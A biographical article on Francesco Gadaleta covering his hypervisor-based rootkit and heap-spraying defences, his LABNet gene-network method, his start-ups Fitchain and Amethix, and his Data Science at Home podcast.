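# Francesco Gadaleta: security researcher, machine learning engineer and host of Data Science at Home

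## Education and doctoral research on software security

Francesco Gadaleta is an engineer who trained in computer security and later moved into machine learning. He hosts the podcast Data Science at Home and has worked as a machine learning engineer and consultant, notably through Amethix Technologies. His doctoral research at KU Leuven in Belgium dealt with how to protect an operating system from malicious software that has already got inside it.

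The known dates in Gadaleta's career begin in 2009. His dissertation, *Virtualisation-based security countermeasures in software runtime systems* (Gadaleta, 2013), is dated September 2013 and lists five papers that he and his co-authors presented between April 2009 and June 2012, in Nuremberg, Pisa, Xi'an, Freiburg and Heraklion. He had apparently changed fields by September 2014, since the dissertation's entry in the University of Liège's repository, online since that month, places him in the university's bioinformatics group. His podcast, Data Science at Home, began in the mid-2010s and had passed 300 episodes by 2026.

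Gadaleta's GitHub profile lists two degrees, without dates: a master's from Politecnico di Milano, in computer engineering, and a doctorate from Leuven, in computer science. The title page of his dissertation calls the doctorate Doctor in Engineering. The two names are compatible, since he wrote the dissertation at Leuven's Faculty of Engineering and thanks his colleagues in the Department of Computer Science in it. The dissertation has no curriculum vitae, so the Milan degree is supported only by his own account. His supervisors were Wouter Joosen and Frank Piessens, of Leuven's DistriNet research group.

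### The problem: a guard inside the building

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It has full control over the machine, and it allocates memory, decides which program runs next and operates the hardware. A rootkit is malicious software that hides an attacker's presence, in the worst case by running inside the kernel. An administrator may load it into the kernel, perhaps believing it to be a driver. Someone with administrator rights may also write it directly into the kernel's memory, or an ordinary user may exploit a bug that lets them run their own code with the kernel's privileges.

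Once there, the rootkit can do anything the kernel can, which makes it very hard to fight from within the infected system. An antivirus program, for example, is a countermeasure, a mechanism added to prevent, detect or repair an attack, but it sits in memory that the attacker now controls. The attacker can overwrite its code, or change the address through which the kernel calls it so that it never runs again. Gadaleta, Strackx and colleagues (2014) write in *On the effectiveness of virtualization-based security*, an overview first presented in Freiburg in 2012, that nobody can guarantee a countermeasure still works after a break-in if it shares a layer with the thing it protects. They also did not think anyone could make the kernel itself reliably secure. Kernels run to millions of lines of code, and the US standards institute NIST had counted 128 new vulnerabilities in Windows Server 2008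 in 2010 alone.

Gadaleta's dissertation places the protection one layer further down, in a hypervisor, which is software that runs one or more operating systems, called guests, as virtual machines and has more privileges than any of them. Intel and AMD processors separate the hypervisor from its guests in hardware, so a guest cannot read or change the hypervisor's memory even when an attacker controls the guest's kernel. This protection assumes that the hypervisor itself is secure. Gadaleta acknowledges that attacks on hypervisors exist, but argues that they need stronger conditions than he assumes, such as physical access to the machine or faulty hardware.

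The drawback is speed, because a transition between guest and hypervisor can take thousands of clock cycles, while an ordinary processor instruction takes between 1 and 50. Gadaleta illustrates this with his own failed attempt to protect return addresses. When a function finishes, the program jumps back to a return address stored in memory. An attacker who writes too much data into a nearby buffer may overwrite that address and redirect the program to a location of their choice. The attempted defence added two instructions, which the hypervisor Xen carried out for the guest. One copied the return address to a protected page when a function began, and the other restored it just before the function ended.

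This was feasible, but every call to a protected function required two trips to the hypervisor. On SPEC CPU2000, a standard collection of test programs, the least affected program went from 717 seconds to 4,007, about 6 times as long, and the most affected went from 114 seconds to 3,676, about 32 times as long. Gadaleta concluded that the method had no realistic chance of deployment except where security mattered above all else. Much of the rest of the dissertation can be read as a response to this slowdown: a countermeasure should use trips to the hypervisor that happen anyway, or avoid them.

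### Hello rootKitty

Gadaleta, Nikiforakis and colleagues (2014) took the first of these routes in *Hello rootKitty*, a paper from the 2011 conference in Xi'an. They started from what rootkits have in common. A rootkit has to divert the kernel to run its own code at the right moments, and it usually does so by overwriting an address that the kernel consults. The most common target is the system call table, where the kernel looks up what to do when a program asks it to open a file or start another program. Of the 14 Linux rootkits they list, 11 modify this table. On a healthy system the table never changes while the kernel is running, so any change is good evidence of an attack.

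The countermeasure starts when the guest boots, before the first ordinary program runs, when the system is assumed to be still clean. A small trusted module inside the guest kernel goes through a list of data structures that should never change, finds each one's physical memory address and length, and passes these to the hypervisor. The hypervisor computes an MD5 checksum (a short fingerprint) of each structure's contents and stores it in its own memory, where the guest cannot reach it. It then makes the module unload, so that an attacker has nothing in the guest to disable. From then on the hypervisor accepts no more entries, because an attacker who knew about the system could otherwise flood it with them.

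The hypervisor runs its checks whenever the guest's kernel switches from one process to another. At each switch, the kernel writes a new value to a control register, a small store inside the processor that here records where the new process's memory map begins. The hypervisor intercepts that write, recomputes checksums and compares them with the stored ones before letting the guest continue. The checks therefore run more often on a busy system, because it switches processes frequently.

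If a checksum no longer matches, the hypervisor reports an attack. It can also restore the original contents if the trusted module supplied a copy of them at boot. The rootkit's code then remains in memory, but nothing in the kernel points to it any more.

Gadaleta and his co-authors built a prototype on BitVisor, a very small hypervisor, and attacked the Linux guest with a minimal rootkit from the internet. The rootkit replaced one entry in the system call table, so that any program making that call with the number 31337 received administrator's rights. The prototype detected the change at the next write to a control register and restored the entry. This is fair evidence that the mechanism works, but it was an easy test, because the rootkit was simple and they had configured the prototype beforehand to watch the table it attacked. In the dissertation, Gadaleta also names Adore-NG, a more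 elaborate rootkit, among those he tried.

The researchers estimated that a running Linux system allocates about 15,000 of these data structures, which they call kernel objects. Checking all of them at every process switch would have made the machine unusable, so the prototype checks the next 100 at each switch and takes 150 switches to complete a round. If a rootkit alters an object just after it has been checked, the change goes unnoticed for the next 149 switches. On a normally loaded machine, this delay was about 6 seconds (the dissertation gives 5 seconds in one chapter and 6 in the next).

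The price of this arrangement is its overhead, the extra time or memory that a countermeasure costs. It varied a great deal with the kind of work:

| Test | Without | With Hello rootKitty | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server answering 100,000 requests | 7.153 s | 7.261 s | 1.5% |
| SPEC programs, average | 161.6 s | 162.4 s | 0.5% |
| Creating a process | 1,222 µs | 1,724 µs | 41% |
| Creating a process and starting a new program in it | 4,082 µs | 5,547 µs | 36% |

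Gadaleta and colleagues report an overhead of 0.005% for the SPEC programs, and the dissertation gives the same figure. Their own averages give 0.5%, so someone probably put a percent sign after the fraction 0.005. The difference hardly affects the argument, since 0.5% is still very little, but it is the better figure to quote.

The 41% overhead is more serious. The checks barely slow a program that computes for minutes, but they repeatedly slow a machine that keeps starting short-lived programs. Compiling the Linux kernel, which starts many such programs, took 7% longer in the dissertation's tests. By the dissertation's count, the records for 15,000 objects took only 469 kilobytes of memory, or 2,344 kilobytes with copies of the contents for repair, compared with the 128 megabytes that the hypervisor reserved for itself at startup.

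### What Hello rootKitty could miss

The authors acknowledge the gaps. An attacker could prevent the checks from running by stopping the kernel from switching processes, but this would freeze the machine, making it hard for a rootkit to stay hidden.

An attacker could more plausibly alter an object, use it, and restore it before it is checked. According to the paper, this is hard because the attacker doesn't know where the object is in the list. In the dissertation, Gadaleta calculates that if 100 of 15,000 objects are checked at each switch, the chance of catching one altered object at any given switch is 100 / 15,000, or about 0.7%. The chance of catching it grows with every switch for which it stays altered, and reaches 100% after 150 switches. An attacker who restores a single object after 100 switches therefore escapes about one time in three. If the attacker needs five objects, scattered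 independently through the list, the chance that none is caught is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. Gadaleta's simulations gave a similar result, with a chance of escape below 0.65% for more than four objects and more than 100 switches.

How reassuring this is depends on how many objects a rootkit needs to alter, and for how long. Gadaleta points to a Linux rootkit from 2012 that had to keep at least five kernel functions diverted while it contacted its controllers. Hello rootKitty would very probably have caught it. An attacker who needs only one brief change is much more likely to escape detection, and the paper's test rootkit needed to change only one entry in one table. Gadaleta and his co-authors suggest checking the groups in random order, which would make the timing harder to predict, but a brief change could still go undetected between checks.

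Hello rootKitty also has to leave much kernel data unprotected, because that data changes legitimately all the time and the system can't tell a proper change from a malicious one. A kernel developer or a separate analysis program must supply the list of unchanging data to protect, and an attack on anything missing from the list goes undetected. In the 2012 overview, Gadaleta and colleagues acknowledge that malware may therefore read sensitive information for at least a while if it restores data in time or never touches the protected data. They compare their system with a stricter line of research, which splits each application and runs its sensitive part in complete isolation. That approach gives much stronger guarantees but requires reworking the applications, whereas Hello rootKitty protects existing software as it is.

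### HyperForce

Hello rootKitty still ran its checks in the hypervisor, which had to find the guest's data in physical memory and map it into its own space before each check. A check running inside the guest could read the data directly, but an attacker could tamper with it. In *HyperForce*, a paper from the June 2012 conference in Heraklion, Gadaleta, Nikiforakis and colleagues (2014) tried to combine direct access with protection by running the check inside the guest and having the hypervisor make sure that it runs and that nobody tampers with it.

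HyperForce uses interrupts to force the check to run. When a device such as a network card needs attention, it sends an interrupt, and the kernel stops its current work to run the device's handler, a piece of code specific to that device. In HyperForce, the hypervisor creates a virtual device that the guest recognizes as an ordinary expansion card, with the security check as its handler. The hypervisor can run the check at any time by making the card send an interrupt, and the guest's kernel does not control when that happens.

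The check's own code also needs protection, because it now stays in the guest's memory permanently. The hypervisor blocks writes to the pages that hold the code and its data, and unlocks them only while the check runs. It does the same for the table the kernel uses to find its interrupt handlers, since an attacker could otherwise point the card's entry away from the check. The processor finds that table through a register, so HyperForce also checks periodically that the register hasn't changed.

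To measure the gain, Gadaleta and his co-authors rebuilt Hello rootKitty on KVM, the hypervisor that comes with Linux, both in its original form and with HyperForce. Using the same hypervisor made the comparison fair, and they averaged ten runs of each test. An unprotected guest moved 5.97 gigabits per second over the network. This fell to 5.26 with the original design, an overhead of 12%, and to 5.71 with HyperForce, an overhead of 4.3%. HyperForce also reduced the overhead of unpacking a large compressed file from 5% to 2.5%, and the time taken by the simplest possible system call from 0.30 to 0.14 microseconds.

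Gadaleta and colleagues also report that the worst-case detection time for 15,000 objects dropped from 6 seconds to 4. This comparison is weaker because the 6 seconds come from the earlier prototype on BitVisor, so the hypervisor changed along with the design. The delay did clearly improve in that it no longer depends on how busy the machine is. The original version checked objects only when processes switched, so a quiet machine could take longer to get through the list, whereas HyperForce gets through it every 4 seconds.

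The case for HyperForce's security is based on its design. Neither the evaluation in the paper nor the corresponding chapter of the dissertation includes an attack on the protected module. One part of the argument also looks weak. According to the paper, an attacker cannot anticipate the checks and remove traces of the attack just beforehand, because the hypervisor alone decides when the checks happen. But the version used for the measurements ran them on a regular schedule, which someone in control of the guest's kernel might well learn by watching. Irregular intervals would be an obvious remedy, and the design allows them.

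### BuBBle

The other part of the dissertation concerns web browsers and draws on work that predates the rootkit papers. *BuBBle* (Gadaleta, Younan and Joosen, 2010) presented a defence against heap spraying, which attackers use when a bug lets them make a browser jump to an address in its memory but not control exactly which one. To improve the odds of reaching the attacker's code, a malicious web page uses JavaScript to fill the memory with thousands of copies of the same text string. Each copy consists of a long run of instructions that do nothing, followed by the attacker's code. If the browser lands anywhere in such a run, it continues to the code and executes it.

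The attack needs long, uniform stretches of memory. BuBBle, which Gadaleta and his co-authors built into Firefox, breaks them up. When the browser stores a string, BuBBle divides it into stretches of about 25 bytes (the length of the shortest useful attack code they could find) and replaces one character at a random position in each with a special byte that instructs the processor to stop and raise an alarm. BuBBle stores the original characters separately and gives any script that reads the string a clean copy, so legitimate web pages work as usual. If an attacker tries to execute the stored string, the processor soon reaches one of the special bytes.

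The average overhead was 4.8% on eight popular websites, including Amazon, Facebook and YouTube. It was higher for scripts that mostly handle text. In the worst case tested, a program that re-encodes a long string slowed from 74.8 to 102.2 milliseconds, an increase of 37%, although Gadaleta and colleagues report 27.3%. Memory use rose by about 5% on average.

The special bytes are placed at random, so two of them can be more than 25 bytes apart, and very short code may fit between them. In the dissertation's simulations, the chance of catching injected code was below 40% when the code was shorter than 10 bytes, and detection was close to certain above 42 bytes. This weakness probably helps an attacker little, because spraying depends on long runs of filler. A bigger limitation is that the prototype guards only JavaScript strings, so an attacker could still spray the memory through another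 language the browser supports, such as Java.

Gadaleta connects this work to the rest of the dissertation with a proposal for companies that run each user's browser in a virtual machine. If one browser detects an attack, its virtual machine could report the source's web address to the hypervisor, which would then block that address for all the other virtual machines it runs. He gives no measurements of the scheme.

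Gadaleta's first suggestion for future work was to close the main gap in Hello rootKitty, which did not protect kernel data that changes legitimately. He expected more complex rootkits to target this data and thought that protecting it would need a different approach altogether. He also suggested running ordinary anti-malware programs under HyperForce, so that an infection could no longer switch them off. He expected hypervisors to spread to mobile phones, where slow processors and small batteries would leave less room for overhead.

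## From genetics research to machine learning companies

Gadaleta's earliest known work outside security is a genetics paper, published in PLOS ONE on 4 November 2014, fourteen months after the date on his dissertation. He wrote it at the University of Liège's Montefiore Institute. *Discovering Main Genetic Interactions with LABNet LAsso-Based Network Inference* (Gadaleta and Van Steen, 2014) presents a method for working out which genes are connected from measurements of each gene's activity. The method fits a statistical learning model to the data to identify possible connections, and the main difficulty is deciding which of them to accept.

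### Too many genes, too few patients

A microarray is a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. If the activity of two genes rises and falls together across many people, one may regulate the other, or both may belong to the same process. Gadaleta and Van Steen wanted to turn a table of these measurements into a network, with a dot for each gene and a line between any two genes whose activity remains related after accounting for all the other genes.

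Regression is a natural way to look for the lines. It treats one gene as the response and finds a weight for every other gene so that the weighted sum predicts the response as well as possible. A weight of zero means no line. But a study usually has far more genes than people. With 199 other genes and only 100 people, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce the measurements perfectly, noise included, and there is no basis in the data for preferring one set. Genes that work together make this worse, because their activity is so similar that it is hard to determine which of them should get the weight.

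Lasso, a form of regression that the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1990s, gets round this by putting a price on every weight. For gene i, it looks for the weights β that minimise

Σₖ (xₖᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxₖⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where xₖᵢ is the activity of gene i in person k, and j runs over all the other genes. The first part is the prediction error. The second part is the penalty, the total size of the weights multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses.

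This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. For a single other gene, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1, let c be the sum of its products with the response, which measures how closely the two move together. If c is positive, raising the gene's weight from zero to a tiny amount ε reduces the squared error by about 2cε but adds λε to the penalty. When 2c is smaller than λ, the total of error and penalty would rise, so the weight stays at zero. With λ at 0.6, a gene with c = 0.2 gets no line in the network, while a gene with c = 0.5 gets a weight of c − λ/2, or 0.2. Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes the square of the weight instead. The penalty on a tiny weight is then almost zero, so practically every gene keeps a nonzero weight and the network has lines everywhere.

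If λ is too high, the model drops real connections, and if it is too low, the model includes noise. Gadaleta and Van Steen chose λ by cross-validation. They fitted the model on two thirds of the data, tested its predictions on the remaining third, repeated this until each third had been used for testing, and kept the λ with the smallest error. Cross-validation is slow, so they did it for only a tenth of the genes.

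### Shuffling the response

Other statisticians had already run Lasso on each variable in turn, and LABNet adds a check on the variables Lasso selects. When several genes are strongly correlated, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may be down to chance. Earlier researchers had tried to stabilise the selection by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, but Gadaleta and Van Steen argue that this does little for highly correlated genes.

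LABNet shuffles the response instead. Suppose Lasso has linked gene A to genes B and C. LABNet randomly reassigns A's activity values among the people, which destroys any real relation between A and the other genes but leaves the correlations among the other genes unchanged. It then runs Lasso again with the same λ and records whether B or C is selected. If B is selected in 90 of 500 shuffles and C in only 12, C's link to A is more credible, because Lasso seems to select B fairly often whatever the response is.

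For each response gene, LABNet keeps the candidates with the lowest counts. The researcher sets how many to keep, which was one in the paper's tests. When many counts are nearly equal, which happens if selection alternates among correlated genes, LABNet also tests whether the lowest count is low enough to be significant. Finally, it draws a line between two genes if either was kept as a candidate for the other.

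One step in the published description is hard to reconcile with this logic. Gadaleta and Van Steen write that they can build the table of links directly from the counts by turning every non-zero value into a link. Taken literally, this would give no link to a gene that never turned up after shuffling, although it is the best candidate. The number of links would also grow with the number of shuffles, because fewer counts would still be at zero. Gadaleta and Van Steen observed such growth and present it as a merit of the method. Their code may well handle the zeros properly, but they don't explain how.

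### The test on simulated genes

Nobody knows the complete network for real genes, so Gadaleta and Van Steen tested LABNet with GeneNetWeaver, a program that takes pieces of known biological networks and simulates the measurements they would produce. The test networks had 50 and 200 genes, and the number of shuffles ranged from 0 to 500. With more shuffles, LABNet found more of the true links, while the number of false ones stayed limited.

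A low rate of false links does not by itself show that a method works well. Two hundred genes make 19,900 possible pairs, almost all of them unconnected, so a method that found no links would be right about nearly every pair. The paper accounts for this by also plotting the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for an empty one.

Their main results compare each gene's position in the predicted network with its position in the true one. A gene's degree is the number of links it has, and the correlation between predicted and true degrees was 0.83. The correlation for betweenness, which measures how much a gene acts as a bridge between other genes, was 0.86. To calculate a gene's betweenness, you find the share of the shortest routes between each pair of other genes that pass through it, then add up these shares. These figures are good evidence that LABNet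 can find the hubs of a network. They are weaker evidence that it predicts individual links correctly, since a gene could have five links in both networks but to different genes in each.

The paper used no real patient data, even though its abstract describes analysing people "with a common trait". Gadaleta and Van Steen expected similar results on real data because GeneNetWeaver starts from real networks, but they had not tested this. They also did not compare LABNet with rival methods.

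Speed might have been a problem too. On one core of an ordinary computer, 500 shuffles per gene took 269 seconds for 50 genes and 2,846 seconds for 200, so four times the genes took more than ten times as long. If that growth continued, a set of 20,000 genes, roughly the human total, would take nearly three months. Using four cores halved the time for 50 genes but cut it by only a third for 200.

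LABNet records that two genes are connected, but not how strongly, which one acts on the other, or whether the effect is to activate or inhibit. It also ignores genes that regulate themselves. Gadaleta and Van Steen suggested adding direction, but thought this would take many more samples or other sources of data. They were already extending the method to build a separate network from each kind of data, such as gene activity, genetic variants and clinical records, and merge the networks.

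### Johnson & Johnson and Abe AI

The date Gadaleta left Liège is unknown, and his career after that is much less well documented. Most of the information is self-description or comes from people promoting a product.

The *Fitchain* page on Gust, a website where start-ups present themselves to investors, has a short, undated biography in Gadaleta's own words. He writes that he worked in the analytics team of Johnson & Johnson, the American healthcare company, and developed "the most predictive models for disease interception" there. Disease interception means catching an illness early enough to stop it developing. The job is plausible after Liège, but he gives no dates and doesn't say what he compared the models with, so his claim that they were the most predictive can't be checked.

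According to the same biography, he was Abe AI's Chief Data Officer in 2017, during a start-up programme that Techstars ran with the bank Barclays. By May 2018 he was a senior advisor to the company, according to *How AI and blockchain help data scientists work on data*, a cryptoradio interview that Gadaleta reposted on his podcast's site.

Abe AI made chatbots for banks. In an interview during the programme, Bizcommunity's *#StartupStory*, founder Rob Guilfoyle said the product combined financial forecasts with a chat app so that customers could ask about their money and banks could spend less on serving them. He also said that getting enough data for machine learning was one of the company's biggest challenges. In January 2019 the financial data company Envestnet | Yodlee announced that it had bought Abe AI to add conversational AI to its software for financial firms (Yodlee's *Envestnet*,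 2019). It is unclear whether Gadaleta was still advising Abe AI by then.

### Fitchain

Gadaleta founded Fitchain in October 2017, also to help solve the problem of access to data. Gust lists it as a Delaware company with three employees and a product still in development, with Daan Gerits as chief technology officer.

A hospital or bank often cannot give its records to an outside data scientist. Data Science at Home's *Founder Interview* (2018) describes Fitchain's solution as "do not move the data, move the model". The data owner and the data scientist would each run software called a POD. The scientist would use this software to send a model to train where the data was stored, and would never see the records.

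This creates a problem of trust, since the scientist cannot watch the training. Fitchain proposed to record the process on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers so that nobody can secretly change it. Gadaleta called the record a "proof of train". In Data Science at Home's *Decentralized Machine Learning and the proof-of-train* (2018), he describes it as a certificate that would give a model an identity and trace its training from its random starting values to its final ones.

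The software that survives is more modest. According to the instructions for Fitchain's verifier, the data owner trains the model on its own machine and puts the result on IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds each file by a fingerprint of its contents. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, similar to the checksums in Hello rootKitty. A verifier then downloads the model, runs it on separate test data and can write a signed score to the blockchain.

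Such a score measures how well the model performs on the test data, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained on the records the owner claims to have used, which a proof of train was meant to guarantee. The scheme also conflicts somewhat with the promise on Gust that no confidential information would ever leave the organisation. The test data also goes onto IPFS, so it can't be confidential, and a trained model can retain traces of its training records.

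In May 2018 Fitchain had a partnership with BigchainDB, a database project built on blockchain ideas. The team planned to connect the PODs into a network by June, design a token called FitCoin to pay for using the platform, and later offer a consumer version. That winter Data Science at Home devoted two episodes to integrating Fitchain with Ocean Protocol, a data marketplace. The integration was meant to let buyers train models on data that stayed with its owner, and Gadaleta described it as work in progress.

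It seems to have stopped there or soon after. The verifier's instructions still have "TBD" where a customer would request a check, the code never had a published release, and its owner archived it on 3 June 2021. There is no clear record of how the company itself ended.

### Amethix Technologies

The verifier carries the notice "Copyright 2018 Amethix Technologies", which links Fitchain to the company Gadaleta has been associated with longest. His profile on Zotero, a reference manager, lists Amethix as his affiliation, and on GitHub he mentions his work at the company. He may have founded or run Amethix, but neither profile gives his title.

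The founding date is also unclear. Companyweb's *Information about Amethix Technologies*, which draws on Belgian company records, gives 30 April 1993. But it also lists resignations, new appointments and a change of address in September 2018, followed by changes to the company's name, purpose, capital and shares that November. Most likely, new people took over an existing company and renamed it, and Amethix as a technology business dates from 2018. Its official line of business is still advertising, which may have been what the company did before the takeover.

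Amethix is a small company with its registered office in Brussels. Companyweb lists no employees, so its directors or freelancers presumably do the work. Its gross margin, roughly what is left of sales after paying for outside goods and services, fell from €338,397 in 2023 to €61,333 in 2024, then rose to €117,093 in 2025. The company lost €14,288 in 2024 and made a profit of €25,936 in 2025. Swings of this size would fit a consultancy that depends on a few contracts. Amethix filed its latest listed accounts in September 2025, and Companyweb shows it as active.

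Amethix's advertised services have changed over time. In the sponsor notes of *Data Science at Home* (2020), it offered data platforms and prediction software for finance, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, logistics and energy. By 2024, Gadaleta was listing defence, robotics and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need repair) in *Data Science at Home*. An undated copy of the company's home page, *Software That Doesn't Fail*, lists military systems first, followed by critical infrastructure and AI.

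The home page advertises "battle-tested software" and round-the-clock operations but names no client, product or deployment. Gadaleta says on GitHub that he builds critical systems for financial technology, insurance technology and the military, and that licensing restrictions keep many of his repositories private, which may explain the missing details. Outsiders therefore can't judge this work as they can Hello rootKitty or LABNet, whose designs and measurements are public.

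His public code consists mostly of small projects: analysis tools in R, low-level experiments in C, and an adapted Rust library for drawing histograms in a terminal. The exception is deeplearning-ahem-detector, which uses deep learning to detect the sound "ahem" and has 438 stars on GitHub. None of his other listed projects has more than four.

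## The Data Science at Home podcast

Gadaleta started Data Science at Home in 2015, about a year after the LABNet paper, and was still releasing episodes in 2026. The starting month is less certain because the dates in the show's feed conflict with its episode numbers. The earliest entry, *Data Science and Bio-Inspired Algorithms*, is dated 8 July 2015 but numbered Episode 3, while Episode 1 is dated 21 December 2015.

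The podcast directory Blubrry dates the same Episode 3, *Data Science and Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2016), a year later. The episode notes there link to articles from August 2015, so they must have been written after July 2015. But July 2016 doesn't fit the numbering, since Gadaleta released Episode 5 on 13 January 2016. The safest starting date for the podcast is 21 December 2015, when he released the episode he numbered first.

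The closest Gadaleta came to giving a reason for starting Data Science at Home was in the note to its first episode, *Predictions in Data Science for 2016* (2015), "It's time to experiment with Data Science at home." He was still sorting out the hosting and told listeners to consider the episode "purely experimental". Later, in a pitch to advertisers, he said he wanted episodes to be fun and easy to listen to but still have strong content.

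After the predictions for 2016, the podcast covered whether data scientists should test their code as software engineers do, and how to enter the profession. In February 2016 Gadaleta interviewed Sebastian Raschka, author of the textbook *Python Machine Learning*. He also spent a few minutes on the old dispute between frequentists, who treat a probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, and Bayesians, who treat it as a degree of belief that new evidence changes. Some early episodes drew on his academic life. *Networks and Graph Databases* (2016) reworks a lecture he gave at the University of Liège, and Eliseo Ferrante, the guest in Episode 3, had been a researcher at Leuven.

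### Growth

The show grew slowly at first. It was most frequent around 2021 and has since settled at about two episodes a month.

| Date | Episode | Episodes per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2015 | 1 | |
| 2 April 2018 | 31 | 1.1 |
| 1 December 2020 | 130 | 3.1 |
| 7 September 2021 | 168 | 4.1 |
| 2 September 2024 | 262 | 2.6 |
| 31 March 2026 | 301 | 2.1 |

In June 2026, the podcast directory Rephonic listed 312 episodes of Gadaleta's show. The newest, about propaganda, came out at the end of May. It was probably Ep. 308 by his own numbering, since the feed has a few more entries than his numbering accounts for. Both figures include repeats, because he sometimes reissues an old episode under a new number, as he did with Ep. 130.

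### Format and funding

Gadaleta alternates between interviews and solo episodes in which he explains a subject. Data Science at Home's *About this Show* gives the usual length as 30 minutes, though the shortest early episode lasted 6 minutes and some interviews run almost 50.

By December 2020 Gadaleta also had a newsletter, a Discord chat group, and live coding sessions on the streaming site Twitch, usually in Rust and Python. He added a YouTube channel in 2024. The newsletter is free and had reached 294 issues by December 2025, close to the number of podcast episodes, so most issues probably announced an episode. He also writes a personal newsletter, Defragzone, and sometimes uses its material on the show. Ep. 286, for example, was based on a Defragzone article against firing programmers and relying on AI.

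The podcast accepts at most two advertisements per episode and sells them through an Amethix email address. Sponsors have included a VPN service, the security company Arctic Wolf, Chapman University in California and a dating site for rich singles. Amethix has often been a sponsor too, so part of the advertising promotes the host's own work. Since 31 March 2026, the episode notes have also linked to Ko-fi, where listeners can donate.

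Some guests worked for the company that sponsored their episode. In December 2021 Gadaleta interviewed Manavalan Krishnan of Tsecond, the episode's sponsor, about collecting large amounts of data. Companies also sponsored his interviews with the founder of the security firm QFunction in June 2024 and with an engineering head at Tonic.ai, which sells synthetic data, in December 2025; in both cases the sponsor was the guest's own company. The episode notes disclose each sponsorship, but listeners have reason to treat these interviews as partly promotional.

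### From algorithms to the AI industry

In 2017 Data Science at Home was mostly a course in machine learning. A series of episodes that August and September covered deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Gadaleta's central point was that training such a network is function optimisation. The program measures how wrong the network's predictions are, then keeps adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error. Later episodes in the series explained what to do when the error stops falling and how to split the work among many processors.

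In October he explained ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right 78.4% of the time, so a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. The advantage disappears if they all make the same mistakes, so an ensemble needs models that are good at different things.

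The next episode was about imbalanced data, which Gadaleta had encountered in his own work in finance, healthcare and social media. If one bank transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that labels every transaction legitimate is right 99.9% of the time but never detects fraud. The same problem arose in testing LABNet.

Gadaleta was already sceptical in these years. In December 2016 he questioned how far anyone could predict the stock market. Within three weeks in November 2017, he released episodes on artificial general intelligence, nine ways to make an AI company fail, and why he thought combining neural networks with genetic evolution was unfeasible.

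Criticism of the industry became a regular subject in the autumn of 2024. Within about three months, Gadaleta covered a possible investment bubble, the secrecy of large AI companies, contradictory advice from venture capitalists, the death of a teenager who had become attached to a chatbot, and AI's use of electricity. The show's description stayed neutral for longer. In July 2024 Gadaleta promised "algorithms and tech tales that are shaping the world", and in December the *About this Show* text was still "Technology, AI, machine learning and algorithms". The show was using "Hype not included" by May 2025, and by June 2026 its motto was "Cutting through AI bullsh*t".

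Gadaleta continued to explain algorithms, as in an October 2024 episode on the claim that large language models compress files better than established formats such as PNG for images and FLAC for audio. The claim has a sound basis, because better predictions make smaller files. If a model gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2, an efficient code needs one bit to store it, compared with three bits at a probability of 1/8. But the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that no lossless method can on average go below a limit set by how unpredictable the data is. Gadaleta asked whether AI could break this limit, and argued that good compression is not the same as general intelligence. Another practical problem is that the recipient needs the same enormous model to unpack the file.

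By spring 2026 the podcast had expanded well beyond AI to cover iPhone spyware, programmable money and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Gadaleta argued that Europe could become technologically independent in three years if it had the political will, whereas rebuilding its defence industry would take twenty.

The episode descriptions are reliable enough for what an episode was about and which side Gadaleta took, but less so for his exact views and wording, since he may not have written all of them. The notes to Ep. 289, on the decline of hacker culture, end with a stray line from the interface of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, warning that it can make mistakes. The notes to Ep. 275 open with "Here's the updated text", which reads like a chatbot's reply.

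### The investment bubble

In episode 262, on 2 September 2024, Gadaleta discussed a recent downturn in AI investment and what it meant for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. He asked whether the gold rush was ending or this was "just a bump in the road".

So far it looks like a bump. Nvidia's revenue rose strongly after 2024, so the collapse that seemed possible then did not happen. It's still unclear whether the investment will pay off, because Nvidia's sales measure what others spend on AI, not what they earn from it.

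In a July 2025 episode, Gadaleta accused Silicon Valley of "blowing billions on glorified autocomplete" and said that investors who couldn't code were funding companies that barely understood their own technology. He was especially scornful of "wrappers", products that only add a nicer interface to OpenAI's model.

The complaint about wrappers is the stronger one, since a company that rents its main technology has little to stop a competitor, or OpenAI itself, from copying the product. "Glorified autocomplete" is a weaker criticism because it describes how language models begin their training, by predicting the next piece of text, but little of what they can do afterwards. He also compared the AI boom with the one around blockchain, during which he had founded Fitchain and planned a token of his own.

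### Artificial general intelligence

In a November 2024 episode of Data Science at Home, Gadaleta discussed an essay in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Gadaleta treated the forecast as salesmanship and gave it about the same odds as his cat becoming a calculus tutor. Three thousand days from the episode would be early 2033, so Altman may still turn out to be right, and AI's progress since the episode has made his forecast harder to dismiss.

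Ep. 296, *AGI: The Dream We Should Never Reach*, came out on 10 January 2026. Gadaleta's guest was Eliseo Ferrante, who had appeared in Episode 3 a decade earlier and was now at New York University Abu Dhabi. According to the episode notes, both are experts who love the technology, and both think that chasing AGI might be the worst thing for AI's future and that the hype around it could kill the field.

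The claim about hype is a forecast that if companies promise AGI and fail to deliver it, investors may also stop funding useful research by people who never promised it. This happened in the 1970s, when governments cut AI funding after researchers had promised too much. The forecast will be wrong if AI systems keep improving fast enough to satisfy the people paying for them. The title's claim that nobody should reach AGI would still stand in that case, and might even become more urgent, but it needs an argument about what AGI would do to people.

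### Detecting machine-written text

In Ep. 273, on 25 November 2024, Gadaleta mainly put questions to two guests: Souradip Chakraborty, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, and Amrit Singh Bedi, who teaches computer science at the University of Central Florida. He asked how reliably tools such as DetectGPT identify machine-written text. DetectGPT compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly reworded versions, since machine-written text tends to score higher than its rewordings.

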